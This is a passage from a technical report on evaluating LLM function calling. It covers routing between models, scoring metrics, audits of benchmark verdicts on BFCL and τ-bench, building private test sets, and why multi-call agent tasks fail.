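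Small models can differ in dangerous ways that average accuracy doesn't show. Of the 116 device requests, 39 were impossible, typically because they named a device that only the other building had. Gemma 4 E2B operated a different device in 87% of these cases. Qwen3.5 0.8B never did, but only because it returned an empty list for every request, including the 77 it should have carried out. Restricting the output to real device names would not have solved the problem, since 53 of the 70 unwanted calls already named a real device.

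Controlling devices accounted for 81% of the API cost, because the prompt lists every device in the building and averages 28,000 tokens. A mid-sized local model also does this task well. Kasnesis and colleagues therefore kept Sonnet 5 only for planning and writing code, and used the best local model for each of the other tasks. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 93.9% and the cost from $12.13 to $2.15. They chose the local models using the same 280 cases on which they measured accuracy, so 93.9% may be slightly too high. In a live test on one installation, a similar division of tasks completed 39 of 46 requests for $0.70, compared with 40 for $2.47 when Claude did everything. Local models alone completed 36.

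A developer can fix such a division in advance if the program always determines which kind of call comes next. Otherwise, a small classifier can choose a model for each request. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier with 67 million parameters on function-calling benchmarks, after correcting some of the benchmarks' labels. It estimates the chance that each of eight models will get the call right, then picks the cheapest model whose chance is above a threshold. If no model seems likely to succeed, it returns the request to the agent, which can ask the user for clarification.

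| Choice of model | Correct answers | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-5-nano | 67.8% | $290 |
| Always GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | $11,330 |
| Always GPT-5.3-chat | 75.6% | $6,620 |
| Switchcraft | 78.3% | $2,750 |
| Perfect choice every time | 85.7% | $400 |

Switchcraft beat every individual model and cost 59% less than the best one. Running the training requests through all eight models cost about $2,300, which the savings would repay after roughly 600,000 requests. The comparison favors the classifier somewhat, because it trained on requests from the same benchmarks. On a benchmark held out from training, it was still slightly more accurate than the best individual model, at about a seventh of the cost, but a simple search for similar past requests did equally well. Switchcraft also detected only 3% of the requests there that no model could answer, down from 57%.

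On multi-turn tasks with simulated functions, GPT-5.4 got 77.3% right, while Switchcraft got 72.7% right at roughly a quarter of the cost. A classifier also becomes outdated quickly. Agarwal and colleagues later tested GPT-6-Luna, which was 4.5 points less accurate than Switchcraft but cost less than a sixth as much. Someone would have to retrain Switchcraft before it could choose that model.

A large general model is the sensible starting point for a new system, because the functions will keep changing and there are no logged requests to train on. Once the functions settle, the developer can test smaller models on the logged requests, including those that no function can serve, and compare results for each kind of call. If a small model is almost accurate enough on a frequent kind of call, fine-tuning it on a few hundred checked examples may be enough, as the experiments with probe-filtered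 training suggest. For rare calls, or calls that can spend money, the savings from a smaller model are unlikely to justify the extra errors.

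## Scoring calls against a reference

To compare two models, or to find out whether fine-tuning helped, a developer needs a score. The usual method compares each call with a reference call, which is the call that a benchmark's authors recorded as correct. Suppose a user asks for flights from Oslo to Lisbon on 3 March 2027 and the weather in Lisbon that day. The reference has two calls with five arguments between them:

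```
search_flights("OSL", "LIS", "2027-03-03")
get_weather("Lisbon", "2027-03-03")
```

The model writes both calls but sets the forecast date to 30 March. Depending on the scoring method, this response gets full, partial or no marks.

### F1, sequence scores and exact match

Precision is the share of the model's items that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's items that the model wrote. F1 combines them:

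F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both function names match, so the F1 score for names is 1.0. Four of the model's five arguments match, and they cover four of the five in the reference, so precision, recall and F1 for arguments are all 0.8. Exact match is 0 because one argument doesn't match.

F1 ignores order. A sequence score accounts for it by using the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of function names that appears in the same order in both lists, with gaps allowed. Here the subsequence contains both names, so dividing its length by the length of the reference gives a score of 1.0. In the full travel request, the reference order is search, weather, weather, booking. A model that makes the same calls but books first still has a name F1 of 1.0, but its sequence score is 0.75 because the longest common subsequence is search, weather, weather.

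| Score | Value for the Lisbon request | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Name F1 | 1.0 | Did the model pick the right functions? |
| Longest common subsequence | 1.0 | Did it put them in the right order? |
| Argument F1 | 0.8 | How many values did it get right? |
| Call F1 | 0.5 | How many complete calls did it get right? |
| Exact match | 0 | Is the whole response right? |

Comparing a model's scores on different metrics can help locate a weakness. When Abdelaziz and colleagues tested Granite on the ToolLLM sets, its sequence scores (0.85, 0.82 and 0.73) were almost as high as its name F1 scores. Its low exact-match scores therefore came mostly from missing or extra functions, and rarely from the right functions in the wrong order.

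*Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025) reports a whole series of scores on 5,000 requests. These are the results for Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Output is valid JSON | 99.6% |
| Right functions | 99.4% |
| Right argument names (F1) | 97.0% |
| Right argument values | 91.7% |
| Complete calls (F1) | 87.3% |
| Whole response right | 83.3% |

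This model's headline score could accurately be reported as either 99% or 83%. The function score is also generous, because it measures only recall and doesn't penalize extra calls.

How a calculation treats outputs that a parser can't read can change a score without any change in the model. *Small Models, Big Tasks* defines its later scores over readable outputs only, but its results seem to count unreadable ones as zero. With three examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B wrote valid JSON 89.4% of the time and scored 88.5% for functions. If unreadable outputs were counted as zero, its score over readable outputs alone would be about 99%.

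F1 also depends on how the results are averaged. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) reports both macro F1, which averages the scores for each item, and micro F1, which pools the counts from all items before computing a score. If a model gets all ten arguments right in one request and the only argument wrong in another, its macro F1 is 0.50 and its micro F1 is 0.91. Macro F1 suits a developer who cares equally about every user, because calls with more arguments count for more in micro F1.

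Any of these scores can be unfairly low if the reference lists only one of several correct responses. Checking the weather before searching for flights is also correct, but it lowers the model's sequence score to 0.5. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026) handles this by storing every valid sequence and scoring the model against the closest match.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard compares calls

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard scores single-turn calls by their syntax trees. A parser turns a call into a tree with the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument. The checker then compares names, types and values, so spacing and the order of named arguments don't matter. For each argument, the reference holds a list of accepted values. In the travel system, an entry might look like this:

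```json
{"get_weather": {
  "city": ["Lisbon", "Lisboa"],
  "date": ["2027-03-03"]
}}
```

Patil and colleagues chose this method because it scales easily to thousands of functions. Kutschka and Geiger add that it avoids the cost and variability of having a language model judge the answers. The leaderboard's early version also executed some calls, but Abdelaziz and colleagues found the tests of web services unreliable because the services were sometimes unavailable or limited the number of calls.

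A syntax tree is less useful for a long conversation, where many different series of calls can be correct. The multi-turn part therefore runs the calls in simulated systems, such as a file system, a messaging service and a travel agency. EvalScope's *bfcl v3* describes a check of these systems at the end of every turn. As Agarwal and colleagues explain the rule, a turn passes if it meets two conditions:

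- The systems end in the same state as they would after the reference calls.
- Every result that the reference calls return also appears among the results of the model's calls.

A conversation passes only if every turn does, but the model can make a mistake within a turn and repair it. In one set of tests, between 12% and 45% of each model's correct turns included at least one failed call. The test setup forced most models to keep making calls after finishing the task, which may have inflated these shares. For Kimi K2.5, the one model that could stop by itself, the share was 17.5%.

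### Categories and weights in version 4

Version 4 has 22 categories. EvalScope lists them along with the weight of each group in the overall score:

| Group | Weight | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | Web search with and without text snippets in the results; memory stored in three different ways |
| Multi-turn | 30% | Base; missing functions; missing parameters; long context |
| Live (from real users) | 10% | Simple; multiple; parallel; parallel multiple |
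| Non-live | 10% | Simple in Python, Java and JavaScript; multiple; parallel; parallel multiple |
| Irrelevance | 10% | Requests that no available function fits, live and non-live |
| Not counted | 0% | Live requests that a function does fit |

In the missing-functions category, the program withholds a function that the task needs, as if the travel system had no `book_flight`. In the missing-parameters category, the user leaves out a required value, such as the passenger's name.

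The weights make the overall score a poor guide to how well a model writes single calls. In a sample run of Qwen-Plus with only ten requests per category, EvalScope got 35.8% for agentic tasks, 37.5% for multi-turn, 85% each for live and non-live, and 95% for irrelevance:

0.4 × 35.8 + 0.3 × 37.5 + 0.1 × (85 + 85 + 95) = 52.1

A model that was right on 85% of single-turn requests therefore has an overall score of 52%. The sample's subtotals also imply that web search and memory count for 20% each. Memory thus has as much weight as all the live and non-live calls together, while the non-live parallel category counts for 2.5%. A developer whose system never searches the web or stores memories should ignore the overall score and combine the relevant categories, weighted to reflect the system's own traffic.

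A model's summary score also depends on which categories the tester ran. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the documentation for the benchmark's software (updated in March 2026), states that any category not run counts as zero. A perfect model tested only on single-turn calls and irrelevance would get 30% overall. The web search category requires an account with a paid search service, and without one a model can lose up to 20 points.

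Overall scores from different versions of the leaderboard aren't comparable. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 90.0%, but the version used then had no multi-turn or agentic tasks.

### Recent scores

The most detailed recent scores come from outside researchers and cover parts of the benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues tested these models with a corrected checker on 100 non-live requests, 139 live ones and 150 turns from the multi-turn conversations:

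| Model | Non-live | Live | Multi-turn, per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 78% | 77% |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 96% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93% | 76% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | 90% | 74% | 65% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89% | 63% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86% | 73% | 39% |

These models now score nearly the same on the non-live requests. With only 139 live requests, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the top five models on that set could easily rank in a different order. The multi-turn scores differ much more.

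Scores for whole conversations are lower because one bad turn fails the conversation. In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured 77.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 38.5% for GPT-5.4 mini on the base multi-turn category. Neither set of scores includes a GPT-6 model.

### An audit of four benchmarks

A score also depends on whether the benchmark's verdicts are right. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, published an audit of this in July. Three experts read the full records of 496 tasks, including every call, result and change of state, at an average of about 11 minutes per task. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%:

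| Benchmark | How it scores | Tasks | Wrong verdicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Database state and text checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model as judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| Berkeley, version 4 | Syntax trees and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model as judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Each rate comes from one model's runs, Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax M2.7 on the rest. Another model would make different mistakes and so run into different faults. The three experts settled disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed, so some of the 92 cases may be matters of opinion.

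On the Berkeley benchmark, the main fault was an overly strict comparison of states. Of the 50 multi-turn conversations that the auditors examined in detail, 25 failed, 20 of them because the final state didn't match the reference. Some of these 20 were real failures in which the model had skipped an action, but in others the difference was a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request.

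One τ²-bench task had a wrong reference answer. A user asked to cancel two reservations and wanted the total cost of the other upcoming flights. Those flights cost $402 and $306, and the model gave the total as $708. The scorer searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights, and failed the run even though every action was right. The paper lists this case under the retail tasks, but it presumably belongs to the airline tasks, which the count of 112 doesn't cover.

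The opposite error is passing a model for doing nothing. In another τ²-bench task, a user wanted to return two orders, and the model transferred the user to a human agent without returning either. The reference was an unchanged database, so the run passed. The auditors count this as a wrong verdict. But the reference may be an unchanged database because the shop's policy forbade the return, a possibility the auditors don't discuss.

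### When a language model is the judge

LiveMCPBench had the highest rate of wrong verdicts, and its scores were unstable. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same setup 23 times on its 95 tasks, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. For each task, a language model writes a new list of criteria, then a model judges the run against that list in a second request, so the same behavior can get different verdicts. The default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the benchmark's paper recommends.

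The tested model's behavior also varied between runs, so the judge doesn't account for the whole spread. The auditors could have separated the two causes by rescoring the same 23 sets of records, but they didn't. The combined variation was still large. Its standard deviation was slightly higher than the 4.7 points expected if each task had an independent 69.4% chance of success.

A single run of each model on LiveMCPBench isn't enough to rank similar models. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, so a gap of up to 15 points could be chance. Averaging four runs of each model would halve that standard deviation.

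Agarwal and colleagues also tried using a strong language model to judge single calls. They stopped because it often accepted calls with slightly wrong values, the kind of error a function-calling benchmark most needs to catch.

The auditors built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, as a remedy. Code first checks facts, such as whether a file or a calendar event exists. A language model judges only matters like the quality of the reply, and it can't overrule a failed check. On 70 tasks with six models, the benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%), and the other 19 verdicts were all too strict.

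The design is sensible, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a scorer that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. By the experts' count, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, completed 64 of the 70 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 66. Tasks this easy include few difficult cases for a scorer, and they make Tool-Veritas, at least in its current form, a poor way to tell good models apart.

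### Correct conversations that failed

*Forethought* gives more examples from the Berkeley benchmark's multi-turn part. Three of its authors also co-wrote the audit, so it isn't independent support for the audit's findings. The cases in which they overturned a failure fall into three groups:

| Group | Reference | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Setup calls missing from the reference | Gets a fare from LAX to JFK, then books | Looks up the airport codes for Los Angeles and New York first, and logs in before booking |
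| A harmless extra call | Posts a message | Checks the login status, then posts the same message |
| Another route to the same result | Gets ticket number 1 | Gets all of the user's tickets, including number 1 |

The last case probably failed because every reference result must appear among the model's results, and a list containing the ticket isn't identical to the ticket itself.

Most of these decisions look right, but the login in the first row is debatable. The user had already supplied an access token, and in the reference the booking works without logging in again. Bhat and colleagues still marked a case as a failure if the model took an unrequested action with real side effects.

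The reviewed scores are much higher, and the ranking changes:

| Base multi-turn category | Automatic score | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.5% | 56.0% |

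DeepSeek-R1 moves from sixth place to third. But the reviewers looked only at failed conversations, so scores could only rise. Any conversation that passed by mistake still counts as a pass.

The review also helped the researchers' own system, *Forethought*, in which small fine-tuned models work out a plan for a larger one. Its six versions gained 18.8 points on average, compared with 11.8 for the eight plain models. One innocent explanation is that Forethought tends to make setup calls, which the automatic scorer penalizes. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody has independently checked the corrected verdicts, and they don't claim that the reviewers were independent of the system's development.

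The time spent is also puzzling, since both papers give a total of about 89 hours. That fits the audit's 496 tasks, but the systems in *Forethought* failed roughly 1,700 conversations in this category alone, which would leave about three minutes for each. The automatic scores, which Bhat and colleagues treat as their main results, are safer to quote, though they are probably too low.

### Errors in the checker and the labels

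To train Switchcraft, their classifier for choosing between models, Agarwal and colleagues needed to score calls from several datasets. They first used the Berkeley checker and found that it rejected many correct calls:

| The model's argument | The reference | Why the checker rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords "haunted house", "mystery" | The same two in reverse order | It compares lists in order |
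| No `page` | `page=0`, which the description gives as the default | It never reads the default |
| "15 June" | "15th June" | It doesn't recognize different ways to write a date |
| A nested object identical to the reference | The same object | It has no entry for the type "object" and stops with an error |
| A table of numbers identical to the reference | The same table | It takes the rows for a list of accepted values |

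On the leaderboard's own single-turn requests, the effect is small. GPT-5.3-chat scored 84.1% with the original checker and 86.7% with the corrected one. On other datasets it is enormous:

| Dataset | Original checker | Corrected checker |
|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI | 0% | 53% |
| xLAM | 17% | 82% |
| Glaive | 44% | 88% |
| Hermes | 60% | 86% |

The Berkeley checker could therefore give a meaningless score on a company's own functions, especially if the functions take nested objects.

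The corrections can also make the checker accept wrong calls. The new checker ignores the order of a list, so it would accept a route from Oslo through Paris and Madrid with the two stops swapped. It also accepts some phrases that a small language model scores as similar to the reference, so it might accept a hotel name that differs from the correct one by a word. Only the developer knows which differences matter for a given parameter, so a good checker needs a separate rule for each parameter.

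The reference labels can also be wrong. ConFETTI has 506 entries from human-written conversations, and Agarwal and colleagues changed 138 of them, or 27%. They corrected 71 reference calls. In one, a user wanted an appointment at 4:20 PM Eastern time, but the reference booked it for 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20. In another, the user wanted the balance of a savings account, but the reference used the checking account number. They also clarified 86 requests, nearly all because the reference contained a year that the user had never given, so a model that asked which year the user meant would have failed.

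GPT-5 flagged suspicious entries, and a person decided on each one. Nobody checked the entries GPT-5 did not flag, so any mistakes it missed are still there.

### Building a private test set

Public benchmarks can't show how well a model handles a company's own functions. Their items may also have entered a model's training data. Abdelaziz and colleagues, for example, couldn't verify whether rival models had trained on the test sets they used. A private test set avoids both problems, and a small team can build one like this:

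1. **Collect requests.** Take about 200 from real logs, remove personal data, and keep the mix of easy and hard ones. With 200 requests and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about five points either way. With 100, it is seven. Fix the date in the system prompt, so that "3 March" always means the same day.

2. **Add requests that should not produce a call.** *PluginEval* (2026) uses two kinds. For some, any call is a mistake. For others, the mistake is calling one particular function that looks suitable, such as `search_flights` for a question about a delay. It passes the second kind even if the model calls a different wrong function, so a stricter rule is to name the right response. Include requests with a missing value too, and accept a clarifying question as correct.

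3. **Write the references.** For each argument, list every acceptable value and decide whether case, format and order matter. Specify an order of calls only where the task requires one. Have two people write the references separately for at least part of the set. Where they disagree, the request is often ambiguous and needs rewording.

4. **Compare states for anything that changes data.** Run these requests on a test copy of the system. Check the fields that should change, such as the passenger and the flight, and check that no other booking or payment has appeared. Leave out fields such as timestamps that differ in every run.

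5. **Count whole requests.** In *PluginEval*, a request succeeds only if the model calls every required function with all the right arguments. This is the best headline figure because a half-finished request is rarely any use. Report it separately for requests that need a call and requests that don't.

6. **Give every failure one label.** The seven outcomes that Yeats and colleagues use are a good start: correct, unreadable output, wrong type, invented name, unnecessary call, missing parameter and wrong value. Add "missing call" and "wrong order" for longer tasks. The labels point to different repairs. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, the model that wrote the wrong number of calls in 36% of tasks got a name or value wrong in only 7%, so better descriptions of the parameters would hardly have helped it.

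7. **Test the scorer.** Before trusting any result, read about 50 passes and 50 failures from different models. Reading only the failures would miss undeserved passes. If more than a few verdicts are wrong, fix the rules or the references and score everything again.

8. **Repeat the runs.** When Agarwal and colleagues ran an earlier group of models 20 times, between 10% and 22% of each model's verdicts changed at least once. Three to five runs per request show which results are stable.

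9. **Compare models request by request.** Suppose two models differ on 20 of the 200 requests, and the new one is right on 14 of these and the old one on 6. The new model leads by four points, but if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 12% of the time. The developer needs more requests before switching.

10. **Keep part of the set unused.** Tune prompts and schemas on one half and measure the final result on the other. Never put the second half into training data or example prompts, and add new requests whenever the functions change.

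## From correct calls to completed tasks

A single-call score doesn't tell a developer how often the travel system buys the right ticket, because most tasks take several calls. Suppose each call is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. A task with *n* calls then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Calls in the task | 95% right per call | 99% right per call |
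|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

If the system catches and repairs a share *r* of the errors, the accuracy per call rises to

*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

With *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.8, this gives 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. Ten-call tasks then succeed 90% of the time instead of 60%, with the same model. A developer can estimate *p* and *r* by logging first-attempt success separately from success after a repair, as Vaghasiya and colleagues do in Tool-Veritas. Errors that nobody noticed also count as unrepaired, so *r* is usually lower than the estimate from the log.

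### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Real errors aren't independent, because they are concentrated in harder requests. Suppose a model gets every call right in half of its tasks and has a 90% chance of getting each call right in the other half. Its average accuracy per call is still 95%, but it completes 67% of ten-call tasks, compared with 60% if every call had the same 95% chance of being right.

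In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe models that copy their earlier behavior, so that after calling a function they tend to call another when they should answer in prose.

Many errors don't make the task fail either. A search for the wrong date adds one step if the model notices, while a ticket for the wrong date costs 164 euros. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected faults such as timeouts into function calls with a probability of 20%, and most of their 15 models completed nearly as many tasks as before. These faults were in the functions, and a model's own mistakes are harder to notice. But models also did better than the formula predicts on APIFlow-Bench, averaging 74% on chains of 20 subtasks instead of the predicted 23%.

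The formula is too optimistic in another respect, because it only counts calls. A model can make every call correctly and still leave half of the request undone or give the user the wrong price. Only a test of whole tasks can detect these failures.

### τ-bench: a user, a policy and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is such a test, set in customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the user, following hidden instructions about who the user is and what they want. The model being tested is the agent, which has a set of functions and a written policy. In one airline task, the user wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and instead offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.

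At the end, a program compares the database with the only outcome that the policy and the user's wishes allow. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the user needed, such as a refund amount. The agent can search in any order and word its replies freely. The check can miss some violations. For example, if the agent processes a return without the confirmation the policy requires, the database still matches the expected outcome and the run passes.

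GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. In a separate test, removing the policy from its prompt cut its airline score from 33% to 11%, but its shop score only from 61% to 57%. It could apparently handle most of the shop's tasks with common sense, but needed the policy for the airline's rules on baggage and refunds.

### Succeeding every time

An average of 61% can describe two very different agents. One might always complete the same 61% of tasks, and the other might have a 61% chance on every task. To separate them, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at one task, the estimate for that task is

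C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With four successes in five attempts, pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. The similar-looking pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success, which suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best. An airline customer gets only one attempt.

Over eight attempts, the first of the two agents would still score 61% and the second 2%. GPT-4o scored just under 25% on the shop's tasks, so its failures were partly tied to particular tasks and partly random.

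Recent models show the same mixture. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a test of 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents, each attempted five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 64% of attempts. It answered 81% of the questions correctly at least once and 41% every time. If each attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, those figures would have been 99% and 11%.

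The choice of score also affects which model ranks first. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* in early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led on success in all five attempts, with 62.5%, while Inkling 2 Small had the highest average, 71.3%. Success in all five attempts is the better measure for a company choosing an agent that will act without review.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times to see what changed between attempts, with the models' sampling randomness switched off where possible. The agents chose a similar mix of actions each time but varied the order. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". A private test set should therefore include several wordings of each important request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The customer-service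 half of the study used only 26 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

### When the user has to act too

In the original benchmark, the user can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecoms domain in which the user can also call functions. If a customer has no mobile data, the agent can turn on roaming in the company's system, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. The agent has to work out what is wrong and talk the customer through the repair.

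GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the shop's tasks and 56% of the airline's, but only 34% of the telecoms tasks. To find out why, the researchers gave the agent a written summary of each problem and control of all the functions, including the customer's. This raised GPT-4.1's score by 18 points and that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, by 25, so guiding a person was a large part of the difficulty. But even when it worked alone, GPT-4.1 failed about half of the tasks, and working alone helped less on tasks that needed more actions. With a user, success was close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

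A manual review found that errors by simulated users also prevented success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of shop conversations and 6% of telecom conversations. These errors, along with the scoring errors described in the previous section, lowered the early results.

Models have since solved the telecoms tasks almost completely. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists top scores of 99.1%, so the test can no longer separate strong models. Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, released a harder banking domain in March 2026. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes 698 documents that the agent must search for rules and procedures, and an average of 9.5 function calls per task. The scores so far:

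| Test | Model | Average success | Success in every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, June 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | under 25% (of 8) |
| Telecoms, June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | not stated |
| Telecoms, late 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 99.1% | not stated |
| Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (of 4) |
| Banking, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (of 4) |
| Banking, December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | not stated |

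The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, whose setup may differ slightly from Sierra's. Even so, the best score has roughly doubled in nine months, but the best agents still fail about half the tasks.

### Messier requests

The users in these benchmarks follow a script with one clear goal. Yu and colleagues studied a large collection of real user logs and picked out three habits that make function calling harder. In the travel system, they might look like this:

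- **Combining requests.** "Find me a flight to Lisbon, check the weather there and in Oslo, and put it all in a note."
- **Leaving things out.** "And the day after?"
- **Changing the kind of request.** The user books a flight, chats about Lisbon's hills, then asks for "a hotel" without saying where or when.

WildToolBench, published in April 2026, has 256 dialogues of four tasks each. A quarter of the tasks need one call and a quarter need several. In another quarter, the model should ask for missing information, and in the rest it should just reply. Language models wrote the dialogues from patterns in the logs, and people checked every call. The users are therefore simulated, although they are more realistic than most simulated users.

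None of the 57 models completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the dialogues. These are six of them:

| Model | One call | Several calls | Must ask | Just reply | All tasks | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 57% | 40% | 52% | 95% | 61% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 44% | 42% | 80% | 57% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 42% | 39% | 78% | 55% | 11.7% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 64% | 37% | 29% | 65% | 49% | 7.8% |
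| ToolACE2-8B | 62% | 38% | 34% | 84% | 55% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 34% | 32% | 84% | 49% | 5.9% |

Scores for whole dialogues are low mostly because errors accumulate across tasks. Gemini got 61% of tasks right. At a constant rate, it would get all four tasks in a dialogue right 14% of the time (0.61⁴), which is almost exactly its real score. However, its accuracy fell from 78% on the first task of a dialogue to 50% on the fourth, where more of the needed information was in earlier messages.

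In the table, xLAM-2-70B, which was trained specifically for function calling, was the best at single calls but completed about half as many dialogues as Gemini. Across the 16 models in the paper's main results, whole-dialogue success has correlations of roughly 0.3 with accuracy on single calls, 0.7 with accuracy on tasks with several calls, and 0.9 with accuracy on tasks where the model must ask for missing information. These figures are rough because there are so few models, but they suggest that recognizing an incomplete request predicts whole-dialogue success better than writing a single call correctly does. Similarly, training with ToolRL's method slightly improved single calls but made customer conversations worse.

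The 15% may understate what models can do today. The models in the main results date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The scoring is also strict, because a task counts only if the model makes the reference calls. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, and its most common error was making redundant calls. Some of these calls may have been harmless checks like those that reviewers of the Berkeley benchmark accepted.

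### How the failures divide

Yu and colleagues also sorted the errors. Here are the shares for four models, with some of the paper's categories combined:

| Error | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 28% | 21% | 18% | 23% |
| Wrong function or missing information | 8% | 20% | 22% | 13% |
| Redundant call | 23% | 16% | 15% | 32% |
| Other call error | 18% | 12% | 11% | 10% |
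| Stopping early | 5% | 7% | 8% | 4% |
| Wrong, invented or mistyped value | 18% | 25% | 27% | 19% |

Incorrect argument values account for about a fifth to a quarter of the errors. Most of the others come from deciding wrongly whether to make a call or which function to call. Gemini tends to omit calls it should make, while GPT-4o more often calls the wrong function. A developer would fix omitted calls by telling the model more clearly that it may act, and wrong calls by describing the functions more clearly.

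In the older study of τ-bench, Yao and colleagues read 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop and found a different mix of errors. In 55%, the agent used a wrong argument or gave the user wrong information. In 25%, it made a wrong decision under the policy, for example by exchanging one item when the user wanted to exchange two and the rules allowed only a single exchange. In the other 19%, it completed only part of the request. Users in τ-bench eventually supply everything the agent needs, so more of the difficulty lies in finding the right item in a large database.

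Neither study has a separate category for calls made in the wrong order. In the long-chain tests described earlier, ordering errors were the most common failure on FuncBenchGen, and faulty final answers were the most common on APIFlow-Bench, but both results may depend on how the tasks were built.

Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten newer leading models to answer its spreadsheet questions. In 57% of them, the model settled on a wrong source or interpretation early and kept to it. An attempt could have several faults, and 51% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures included a modeling, scaling or adding-up error. The agents in this test mainly write code and read files, so these percentages may not apply to agents that use a booking system.

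### Better calls or better understanding?

Some of this evidence suggests that agents still need better calls more than anything else. As earlier sections described, wrong values are the main problem on ComplexFuncBench's booking tasks, and even leading models get most of ParamBench's calls wrong. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues. Errors also accumulate over long tasks, so raising accuracy from 95% to 99% per call more than doubles the success rate at 20 calls. This view best explains failures where the request is clear but the functions have complicated parameters or the chain of calls is long.

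On one view, a model can write excellent single calls and still disappoint users because it plans poorly or misunderstands the task. The evidence for this view comes from tests where the calls themselves are fairly ordinary. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that giving the agent exactly the documents it needed raised the best banking score only from about 25% to 40%. Strong agents were also better than weak ones at knowing when to stop. According to Sierra, many models made the expected calls and then added an unrequested one, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of the basic tasks, but on only 46% of the tasks that required resolving an ambiguity.

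However, the banking result is inconclusive. By the simple formula, a model that got 91% of its calls right and interpreted everything else correctly would also have a 40% success rate over 9.5 calls.

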